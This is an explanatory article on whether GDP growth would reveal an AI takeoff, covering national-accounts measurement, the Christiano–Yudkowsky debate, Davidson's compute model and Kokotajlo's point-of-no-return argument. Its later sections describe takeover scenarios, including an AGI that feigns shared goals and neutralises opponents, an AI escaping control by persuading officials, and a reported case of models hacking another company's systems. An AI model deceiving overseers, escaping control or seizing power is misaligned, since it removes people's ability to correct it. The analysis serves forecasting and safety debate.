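# Would GDP Show an AI Takeoff? Economic Indicators and the Case for a Slow, Messy Transition

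## What GDP measures and what an AI takeoff is

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard measure of the size of an economy, and AI forecasters often use its growth rate to judge how far a takeoff has progressed, though they disagree about how well this works. Some expect growth to speed up visibly before AI becomes powerful enough to decide the future. Others think GDP would change too late to serve as a warning, or might not reflect the takeoff at all. Still others think large technological transitions are slow and messy, which would leave people time to steer this one. The disagreement is partly about AI itself, but it also comes from what GDP counts and what each writer means by "takeoff".

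### What GDP counts

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, uses this definition, according to *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024). "Final" means that a loaf of bread counts but the flour the baker bought for it does not, because the loaf's price already includes the flour. The income earned from production should add up to the same total as the spending on it. In practice the income total, called gross domestic income, differs slightly because BEA estimates it from different data.

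Unpaid work mostly falls outside the count. Cooking a meal adds to measured GDP when a restaurant does it and adds nothing when someone cooks the same meal at home, an example from Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. (Philip Trammell is a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI.)

Nominal GDP measures output at current prices, so it rises when prices rise, even if nobody makes anything more. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. For example, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put nominal growth at an annual rate of 6.2% and real growth at 4.3%. Economists nearly always mean real growth when they say just "growth". Gross world product (GWP) is real GDP summed over all countries, and forecasters interested in the global transition tend to use it.

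Productivity is real GDP divided by the inputs used to produce it. Labour productivity, the most common measure, is real GDP per hour worked. Total factor productivity divides real GDP by a combined measure of labour and capital. Both are calculated from real GDP, so any flaw in real GDP also affects them.

No one can add apples to oranges, so statisticians need a rule for combining quantities of different goods into one growth rate. Trammell writes the rule for consumption, and real GDP follows the same logic:

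growth of real GDP = the sum, over all goods, of (spending share × growth in quantity)

A good's spending share is the fraction of all spending that goes to it. If a good takes 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to the total.

BEA's handbook chapter *Estimating Methods* gives an example with two goods, apples and oranges. In year 1 people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents, spending $5, of which 40% goes to apples and 60% to oranges. In year 2 they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents, spending $9, so nominal output grows by 80%. The quantity of apples doubles and the quantity of oranges falls by a third. Weighting these changes by the year-1 shares gives real growth of 0.4 × 100% − 0.6 × 33.3% = 20%.

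That 20% depends on using year 1's prices. Oranges became more expensive relative to apples in year 2, so the fall in the quantity of oranges counts for more at year 2's prices, and real growth is only 5.9%. Both figures are valid, and BEA takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors (1.20 and 1.059), which gives growth of about 12.7%.

Chain weighting does this for each pair of adjacent periods, using the prices of both, and then multiplies the results together to form a long series. The weights therefore change with prices and spending instead of being fixed by one year's prices.

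### From growth rates to doubling times

People arguing about takeoff usually describe growth by its doubling time, because steady growth compounds. At a constant annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. Growth of 3% a year doubles output in about 23 years, 9% in about eight, 19% in about four and 100% in one.

The 4.3% American figure for the third quarter of 2026 is an annual rate, meaning that BEA reports the quarter's growth as if the pace held for a full year. Output actually grew about 1.1% over the three months. If the 4.3% rate lasted, output would double in between 16 and 17 years. Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. Fixler and colleagues calculate that nominal growth between 1999 and 2022 averaged 4.62% at an annual rate, with a standard deviation of 5.92 points, though that period includes the very large swings of the Covid-19 pandemic. One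 fast quarter is therefore weak evidence of a takeoff. A four-year doubling would take four years to complete, but growth near 19% a year would be hard to miss well before then.

### What takes off

The definition of takeoff at the start of this section follows one that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for the research group AI Impacts. It uses the vague term "influence", which writers have made precise in ways that don't always agree.

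One way to measure a takeoff is to track capability, meaning what AI systems can do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy covers an earlier stretch, from AI that is still below human level but already has a huge impact to AI at human level, because Davidson thinks that stretch is the bigger crux. His main metric, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Because the metric is based on what AI could do, AI may reach the 20% mark while firms use it for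 almost none of that work.

A takeoff can also be measured by economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the best-known test of this kind, which calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Under this definition, fast growth in output is the takeoff, so the only open question is whether GDP statistics would capture that growth.

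One can also track power over events, meaning who or what determines how things turn out. AI could gain this power without selling much. For instance, a laboratory that kept its best systems for its own use might earn little revenue from them but have a great deal of influence over what happened next. A takeoff in capability also need not be a takeoff in power, since a very capable system under secure human control has not taken power from anyone.

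The power sense needs its own milestone. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offers the point of no return, which is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. People could pass it while governments, firms and markets carried on as usual, if nothing they could still do would make much difference. (The next post in the series is titled *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*.) Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that this point comes years before GWP starts to accelerate, though he allows that it could come years after.

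So someone who uses GDP to detect a takeoff in the capability or power sense is assuming that it would show up in output. It might show up late or not at all, for three reasons. Reporting lag is the time between economic activity and a reliable official figure for it. Adoption lag is the time between a technology working and enough people using it to change total output. The weighting effect is that goods that become very cheap lose weight in real GDP, which can keep measured growth low however long one waits.

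### Reporting lag

Of these, reporting lag is the easiest to pin down, because BEA publishes both its timetable and its record of revisions.

BEA publishes an advance estimate of each quarter's GDP about 30 days after the quarter ends, a second estimate at about 60 days and a third at about 90 (BEA, 2026). It then revises the figures in an annual update each autumn. The update that it began releasing on 30 September 2026 covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), that update added tabulations of business tax returns for 2023, but even preliminary tax data for 2024 were not yet available. The best data, which come from tax records, thus enter GDP about two years and nine months after the end of the year they cover.

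BEA also does a comprehensive update about every five years, most recently in 2023. This update adds the results of the five-yearly economic census, revises figures much further back in time, and may change the definitions and methods behind the accounts.

Between 2000 and 2024, the third estimate of real GDP growth differed from the advance estimate by an average of 0.52 percentage points, and BEA reports that these revisions have become smaller since 2014. Fixler and colleagues compared early estimates for 1999 to 2022 with the latest available ones, most of which had been through at least one comprehensive update. They found an average absolute revision of 1.21 points from the advance estimate, 1.18 from the second and 1.19 from the third, so waiting two months for the third estimate brought hardly any gain in accuracy. Upward and downward revisions to the advance estimate cancelled out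 almost exactly, which means it was noisy but not biased.

GDP estimates are noisiest for the components where an AI boom would show up early. The average revision from the advance to the latest estimate was 1.08 points for consumer spending, compared with 4.72 points for equipment and intellectual property products, which include servers and software, and 8.31 points for business structures, which include data centres.

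The figures for 2026 show what this looks like as it happens. The first row below comes from BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) for the first quarter, except for its last entry, which comes from the September edition of the release.

| Quarter of 2026 | Advance | Second | Third | After the September annual update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
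| First | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Second | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% (same release as the third estimate) |
| Third | 3.4% | 4.3% | due 23 December | – |

Investment accounted for much of the third-quarter jump in growth. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices. When the price index is lower, the same spending counts as more real software investment. Someone checking the growth figures for signs of AI in November would have seen faster growth than in October, partly because a price series had been corrected.

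Estimates can also be delayed. After the US government shutdown of late 2025, BEA never issued the third estimate for that year's third quarter, planned for 19 December. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026) replaced it on 22 January. BEA describes its advance estimate as the timeliest in the world, and if that is right, a full figure for GWP must take longer than the US advance estimate.

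Fixler and colleagues note that the earliest GDP estimates rest on partial data, with trend projections where data are missing. These projections assume that the coming months will resemble the past ones, which is usually sensible but would be a poor assumption at the start of a takeoff. Past revisions give some support to this concern. Early and latest estimates mostly agree, but the exceptions that Fixler and colleagues pick out all came at sharp turns in the economy, namely the recovery from the dot-com bust, the first quarters of the 2008 recession and the Covid-19 pandemic. These episodes are few and the larger ones were collapses, so they are a weak basis for a precise estimate of the error in a boom.

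Still, reporting lag is a modest obstacle to detecting explosive growth. A rise from 3% growth to 19% is 16 percentage points, about thirteen times the average revision, and nothing in BEA's record suggests that early estimates could miss a change that size for more than a quarter or two. The lag matters more when the change is very small or very fast. A rise from 2% to 3% is smaller than the average revision, so analysts would need several quarters, and perhaps an annual update, before they could trust it. A takeoff might also be too quick for quarterly statistics. If output had started to surge on 1 October 2026, the first GDP figure to include any of the surge would be the advance estimate that BEA's *Release Schedule* lists for 28 January 2027, almost four months later. A fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, which lasts days at most, would have ended in early October.

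## The view that growth would speed up before the most powerful AI arrives

Paul Christiano's growth test comes from his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), which is mostly about the years before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before superintelligence arrives. He contrasts this with a fast takeoff, in which weaker systems have little effect compared with the first real AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). In that case, growth would jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of growth around 30%.

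### Christiano's argument

The argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military capability as the better one would. If both premises are true, the most powerful systems will arrive in an economy that is already growing very quickly. Christiano suggests that AI which is merely very powerful might produce growth of, for example, 50% a year, and that going from there to 100% would likely take years rather than months or decades.

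The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Christiano defends partly on economic grounds. Suppose a firm can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half as much would have bought an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and six months of absurd profits would have repaid the investment. Someone should therefore have made that investment already. The same reasoning applies to military power, since a rival could have spent less money sooner, gained a pretty large advantage and used it.

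This is why Christiano treats world output as a barometer. Faster growth is one simple consequence of powerful AI, and he thinks it's a good guide to the others, including the military ones. (Kokotajlo's case against GDP as a metric is largely a case against this step.)

The growth test is his prediction that a four-year doubling of world output will come before the first one-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. As Kokotajlo restates the test, the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise any one-year doubling would pass the test, because it falls within a four-year interval in which output at least doubles.

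A measurable test appealed to Christiano because it is hard to settle whether progress is "gradual" when almost any invention looks gradual on some graphs and sudden on others. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their online debate, he says his only general way to identify developments that people cared about was whether they were worth a lot of money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent, had argued for a very fast takeoff since at least 2008.

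The answer also affects what people should do now, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in his account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a slow takeoff, people can test AI systems slightly below human level and governments have time to react, so it makes sense to build influence over policy. In a fast takeoff, technical safety work has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error on systems close to the dangerous kind.

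### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to carry on at about 5% a year until one day "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". (The 5% was his recollection of current world growth, which Christiano corrected to 3–4%.) He rejects the idea that growth will climb through 30% on its way to 3,000%. If an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling of world output, he is willing to predict that no four-year doubling will come before it.

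Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will exist before the decisive one, but he doesn't think it has to exist for long or do very much. He compares AI development to a nuclear reactor, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. If the number is 0.999, the chain reaction dies out, while in a nearly identical reactor at 1.001 it grows without limit. An AI that can improve itself might have a similar threshold. He also points to chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world.

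Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting them for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused ability. AI companies, he argues, are trying to make their systems useful and would pick up any such gain early. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce very general intelligence, whatever evolution was selecting for. Neither argument settles much, because there's only one example of the transition to human intelligence, and it's hard to know how much of its abruptness came from how evolution works and how much from intelligence itself.

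Yudkowsky also replies that regulation, more than a shortage of good ideas, holds back much of the economy. A vaccine that can be designed in a day takes years to get approved for sale. An AI that could build houses would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. He imagines that the company that ends the world will have the technology for a true self-driving car, which regulators would have taken a few more years to approve. On this account, AI could improve steadily for years with little effect on GDP before a system powerful enough to ignore regulators arrives.

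Christiano thinks this is unlikely for the whole world, even if some jurisdictions refuse to build. He lists factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines as places where AI could add a lot. Yudkowsky answers that regulators in different countries tend to make the same mistakes, and notes that the whole developed world rejects open borders. Yudkowsky's argument looks strong for housing and medicine but weaker for chips and data centres. For world growth to stay ordinary, regulation would have to hold back growth in nearly every large economy at once.

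Christiano also has a more general reply, based on when AI would overtake people. At some point AI makes the whole field of AI research, including its human researchers, twice as productive as it would otherwise be. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He sees no reason to think AI would make almost no difference until it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is improving itself about as fast as they can improve it, which suggests that its impact would then double in about a year rather than in weeks. If some system could take off in a day, a system years earlier could have taken off in a month, so the earlier one would have done so first.

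He names conditions under which he'd be wrong. He says a hard takeoff becomes very likely if people won't or can't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then one day become willing. His argument also relies on heavy investment, because a crowded and well-funded field leaves few large gains for a newcomer to find. In 2021 he put spending on AI research and development at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach something like trillions. Yudkowsky thinks even trillions might not be enough, because inventors often succeed outside the areas that get most of the money. For example, total spending on transport didn't produce the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

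The two men tried to make a bet on this. Christiano predicted that world output would grow 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe. He thought this very likely, though it might come too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to get. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own. They did not agree on terms that night, partly because Yudkowsky could only win at the end of the world. They also looked for a nearer-term bet on Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Christiano guessed that its value might quickly rise to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky had no confident forecast of his own.

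A year of 10% growth caused by AI would be strong evidence for Christiano's view, but a year of 3% growth would be very weak evidence against it unless it came shortly before the most powerful AI. Nobody would know at the time whether it had.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* argues that if governments can keep AI out of housing and medicine, the world could have very strong AI tools for some time without getting rich from them. Those tools might still be available for work on AI safety, which is much of what people hope to gain from a slow takeoff, but the growth test would not detect such a period.

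### A two-part economy

Steady progress can also fail the test for reasons other than regulation. In the debate, Christiano describes output as x + y, where y is the AI part and grows faster than x. The result depends heavily on how much faster y grows. The invented economy below illustrates this and is not a forecast.

Suppose the economy has two parts, AI and everything else, and total output is their sum. AI starts at 1% of the total and its output is multiplied by g every year, while everything else grows 3% a year. The table shows the growth of total output in each year.

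| Year | AI doubles yearly (g = 2) | AI triples (g = 3) | AI quadruples (g = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 8.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 42.3% | 113.4% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 85.9% | 209.9% |
| 6 | 24.1% | 136.8% | 270.1% |

When g is 2 or less, total output never doubles in a year, because the 3% part always keeps total growth below the growth rate of the fastest part. Output does eventually double over a four-year period, so this economy has a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

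When g is above 2, a one-year doubling comes sooner or later, and the question is whether a four-year doubling has finished before it starts. Let s be AI's share of output at the start of a year. Over that year total output is multiplied by

s × g + (1 − s) × 1.03

which equals 2 when s = 0.97 ÷ (g − 1.03). The first one-year doubling therefore starts when AI reaches this share. Four years earlier, AI output was smaller by a factor of g⁴ and the rest was smaller by a factor of 1.03⁴, or about 1.126. As a fraction of its later level, total output was then

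s ÷ g⁴ + (1 − s) ÷ 1.126

and the economy passes the test if this is one half or less. With g = 3, the one-year doubling starts when AI is 49% of output, and the fraction is 0.46, so the economy passes. With g = 4, the doubling starts at only 33%, the fraction is 0.60, and the economy fails. The dividing line is at a g of about 3.2.

AI's starting share doesn't appear in the result. A smaller start delays the moment when AI reaches the critical share, but it doesn't change the four years before that moment. (AI does have to start small enough to need at least four years to get there.)

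Christiano has used almost the same calculation, with AI output tripling every year. A few years after the essay, he guessed that revenue from AGI-like systems was in the billions of dollars and growing by a factor of two to four a year. That range includes the dividing line, so nobody could tell from revenue growth at that pace which side of the line the economy will end up on.

Revenue is also the wrong measure of an AI company's contribution to GDP, which counts value added. This is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for the things it uses up in production. If an AI company sells $10 billion of services and pays a cloud provider $7 billion to run them, its own value added is $3 billion. Some AI revenue also replaces other spending. Christiano thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by redirecting existing technology research budgets. But revenue can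 also understate the value of AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that when several companies compete, they may earn much less from a product than the value it produces.

And g would have to stay high until AI made up a third to a half of the economy. Tripling sales is much easier for a small company than for an industry that already accounts for a third of world output. If g falls as AI grows, the economy spends longer at intermediate growth rates and is more likely to pass the test. If AI speeds up its own development, as Yudkowsky expects, g could rise instead. The result depends on g in the last few years before the first one-year doubling, and present growth is a weak guide to that.

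The last column of the table shows why a slow takeoff in technology might still look fast in GDP. AI output quadruples every year, so it's a straight line on a logarithmic graph. But total growth in the two years before the table begins would have been 3.2% and 3.8%, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary data revisions. Three years after the 3.8% year, growth is 42%, and the year after that output more than doubles. This economy has a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though its AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

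With g = 4, the first one-year interval with 10% growth would still start about two years before the first one-year doubling, which gives some warning. That is less than Christiano's test requires, but much more than Yudkowsky's three seconds.

Christiano's main objection to using the sum as a forecast is that AI and human work are often complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. AI would then raise output in the rest of the economy while its own share was still small, so growth would pick up earlier. He thinks even modest complementarity slows the takeoff significantly. Critics answer that full automation has such large advantages that complementarity will hardly matter in practice. The sum also holds relative prices fixed, so it leaves out the weighting effect.

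These considerations have changed Christiano's view somewhat. He gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance when he wrote the essay, and later raised this to 40–50% under the same definition. Nearly all of the probability was on cases close to the line between fast and slow. He put the chance of an abrupt takeoff below 10%, depending on the definition.

### Timing what AI could do

The post on GDP and slow takeoff ends with the question of which metrics would have shown computers replacing typists, given that GDP didn't. One possible answer is to count tasks, as Tom Davidson did in his report for Open Philanthropy. He considered timing the rise in GDP growth from 5% to 30%. He liked that anyone could measure it, but AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks kept the effect on GDP small or very delayed. So he timed the move from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks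 to AI that could readily automate 100%.

"Readily" means organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. It also requires enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace the people doing those tasks. At the 20% mark, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson gets this figure from a world GDP of about $100 trillion, half of which goes to labour. He calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as automated driving could reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

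Davidson estimates the length of the takeoff using "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. His best guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. Human investment alone would increase the effective compute of the largest training run about tenfold every two years, so the takeoff would take eight years. A fuller model with more bottlenecks gives 12 years. When Davidson lets AI automate part of the research and the wider economy, the estimate falls to five years.

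He then ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median takeoff lasted about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. His personal estimate has the same median but a wider spread, from 0.3 to 20 years, because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress as well as delays in training and deployment. He expects superintelligence less than a year after the end of this period.

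The model has no sudden jumps, but its median of three years is still shorter than the four-year interval in Christiano's test. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The median isn't a forecast of economic growth, though, because firms might adopt the AI much more slowly.

Davidson admits that the share of tasks AI can do will be hard to measure in practice. The economy also has no fixed list of tasks, since people keep inventing new ones and AI will add more. And whether AI "can" do a task depends on how much someone is willing to pay for it.

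## The view that control could be lost before growth speeds up

Christiano expects the most powerful AI to arrive in an economy that weaker AI has already sped up. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay against GDP as a metric argues that nobody can count on this, because people could pass the point of no return before growth speeds up. He calls his arguments inconclusive. He mainly claims that growth and the point of no return are too loosely linked for anyone to judge from gross world product how close the danger is.

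### One cause, two effects

Kokotajlo argues that only AI is likely to speed up world growth within about twenty years. He doubts that space mining, fusion power or 3D printing would do so. Faster growth would then result from AI capabilities, after some delay. The point of no return would also result from AI capabilities, but it might require different ones and would have its own delay.

Suppose AI good enough to transform industry exists in 2030 but takes six years to spread, so growth picks up in 2036. AI good enough to take over a government arrives in 2033 and needs one year to do it. People then lose control in 2034, two years before growth picks up, even though the economically useful AI came first. If that AI had spread through industry in less than four years, growth would have picked up first.

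Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects loss of control and faster growth to happen at about the same time. They would have to show that the capabilities involved are closely related and the delays similar. This is a good argument against using growth to judge when control might be lost. But uncertainty about both dates only makes a gap likely, and he relies on a list of scenarios to argue that loss of control could come first.

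Several versions of this view assume that taking power could be quicker than transforming an economy. Speeding up world growth means designing and testing new products, building factories and displacing established firms, which could take years even with excellent AI. Political and military change can be faster, and European conquest before the Industrial Revolution has been offered as an imperfect precedent. Taking power might also require less AI. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day to run one very good AI adviser.

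An AI might escape human control without taking over a government, just by persuading officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. In 2020 those critics were a tiny group, mostly researchers and bloggers. They have since gained powerful allies, but some of the people in charge already doubt that there is much danger. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 the heads of several AI companies urged slower development, while President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax".

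In other scenarios, the best AI never reaches the market, or its harm doesn't depend on the market. Superpowers in a cold war might hoard their best systems, and growth would stay ordinary because nobody could buy the technology. AI could also make persuasion so easy that public reasoning deteriorates and societies become less able to solve the problems AI creates. Destruction might also be easier than speeding up growth. Kokotajlo points out that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth.

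The remaining possibility is that AI research moves very fast. If AI tools help people build better AI tools, several generations could appear while firms are still adopting the first. By the time the first generation raises growth, a later one might already have taken control.

Kokotajlo thinks GWP is a poor guide whether or not AI gains all these skills together. If the skills for business, politics and war arrive together, he expects a fast takeoff in which growth rises too late to matter. If they arrive separately, the dangerous ones could come first. Christiano can accept that the skills arrive together and still expect a warning, because weak and expensive versions would come first and earn money. Much therefore depends on how long those versions last before something much better replaces them. When the two later discussed the essay, Christiano still expected growth to rise first. He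 argued that AI products would be developed much faster than past products, fast enough to speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions appeared. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his position much.

### Five substitutes for a growth test

Kokotajlo proposes judging a takeoff by what the world is like in the "crucial period", which leads up to the first major point at which people could lose control. The more these conditions hold during that period, the slower the takeoff:

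- Warning shots: smaller AI failures happen before catastrophic ones, so people can learn from them.
- Diversity of systems: the AIs that matter differ from one another, instead of all being adapted copies of one model that might share the same flaw.
- Awareness of risk: many more people are seriously worried about AI than before.
- Number of leading actors: progress is spread across many projects instead of a few.
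- Strangeness of events: important things happen quickly, and new technologies have changed the strategic situation in unexpected ways.

If the world has become strange by the time the decisive AI systems arrive, that suggests a slow takeoff, because weaker AI has had time to change it. But this strangeness isn't clearly good news, since it could make plans obsolete just when people need them.

These conditions are a better guide than a growth rate to whether people would have a chance to respond, but they are hard to apply. Kokotajlo sets no thresholds, and some conditions could hold while others fail. Nobody can identify the crucial period with confidence until it is over, which is also a problem for the growth test. Still, people can look for some of the signs now. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an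 AI startup, which is a plausible warning shot that people noticed without GDP figures.

Kokotajlo expects his conditions to correlate with Christiano's test, though probably not very strongly, and he describes two scenarios in which they disagree.

In one scenario, firms take several years to adopt new technology widely. Weaker AI systems are already very profitable, many developers are competing, and smaller failures have alarmed people. This is a slow takeoff by Kokotajlo's conditions. Then someone builds an AGI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. It needs little time to neutralise its opponents, so people lose control while earlier inventions are still spreading. By the time those inventions reach the whole economy, research has advanced so far that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%, which makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's test.

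In the other, a government and a leading technology company take over the country's major computing centres and build a human-level AI by scaling up existing designs. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year, so few employers would use it to replace a person. It is nevertheless clever enough to neutralise its opposition quickly. Growth then rises only gradually, because the AI is expensive, computing power is scarce and some restrictions on its use remain. World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though people lost control before growth sped up.

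Neither scenario is evidence that events will go this way. Both assume that AI could gain control with much less than it would need to transform the economy, which Christiano disputes. But they show that someone could know the whole path of GWP and still not know whether people had time to act.

### Three objections

One objection is that any measure will be an imperfect guide to the point of no return, and GWP is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo prefers a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else. This is reasonable for deciding what to worry about, but less helpful for settling who was right, because two people could live through the same decade and disagree about whether awareness of risk had been high. Christiano wanted a measurable test partly to avoid this problem.

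Another objection is that major economic uses of AI would surely come before the point of no return, so their absence in 2020 was evidence against an early loss of control. Kokotajlo mostly concedes this and agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better guide than GWP. The objection is less reassuring now that AI has large commercial uses.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a loss of control, so at least some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that growth speeds up only once AI has automated an unusually large fraction of the tasks people do, say 30%. He thinks it "doesn't seem crazy" that AI able to do that much could also cause at least one kind of point of no return.

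That guess depends on which tasks make up the 30%. Bookkeeping, driving and customer service account for a lot of work, but doing them wouldn't give anyone control of a government. A much smaller set of tasks that included hacking, persuasion and AI research might be enough.

The reply also has a problem with timing, because growth depends more on how quickly AI takes over tasks than on how many it has already taken over. Suppose AI takes over another 5% of the original tasks each year at no cost, the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and output would otherwise grow 3% a year. Output in the first year would then grow by about 8.4% (1.03 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.084). This calculation leaves out a lot, including the need for new equipment, but in it growth nearly triples when only 5% of tasks have been automated, and reaching 30% takes six years.

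Kokotajlo could still be right if adoption is slow. Firms that use AI for 5% of tasks may have access to systems that could do 30%, and the point of no return depends mainly on what the systems can do. His reply holds only if the adoption lag is long, so it is weakest if Christiano is right about how quickly firms will turn new AI into products.

Kokotajlo has since explained that by a noticeable acceleration he meant world growth of 9% a year or more. This makes his forecast easier to satisfy. If people lost control while the world economy was growing at 7%, he would count that as before the acceleration, though growth at more than twice its usual rate would already be a striking signal. He has also become more confident, later writing that the point of no return will probably come before the acceleration and that most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios in which it does.

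### AI research inside laboratories

The most important version of this argument now is about AI research, because it doesn't require a coup or a secret government project. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers to buy it or regulators to approve a product. If each model greatly sped up development of the next, AI could become far more powerful while other firms were still adopting earlier versions.

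Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this possibility in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better algorithms let a developer train more capable AI with the same computing power, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The model separates "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop, so AI research can accelerate without output accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in broad capabilities, and expect the fastest progress in areas where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics.

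This is only half of what Kokotajlo's argument requires. An AI that is excellent at improving algorithms can't necessarily manipulate a government or run a war. Narrow progress would have to lead to broader ability, perhaps because a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn new skills from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible but don't assume it will happen.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on how much of its research AI already does, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this regularly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person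 supervises. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work but is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

These figures come from Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then graded the level of automation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, Claude could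 lead many more tasks without speeding up progress much.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached an "automated research intern" by its own measurements. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, discusses a chart from OpenAI's report on its researchers' use of coding agents. The median researcher's daily spending on these agents rose from close to zero in February to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that a steep rise beginning in late July came from access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's researchers clearly use coding agents much more than they did, but their spending is a poor measure of how much the agents produce.

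There are few good estimates of how much AI speeds up research overall. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as Benzinga (2026) describes it, says that AI makes the company's research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Anthropic lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about this risk. METR criticised the staff survey behind those conclusions, including its sample size and the framing of its questions.

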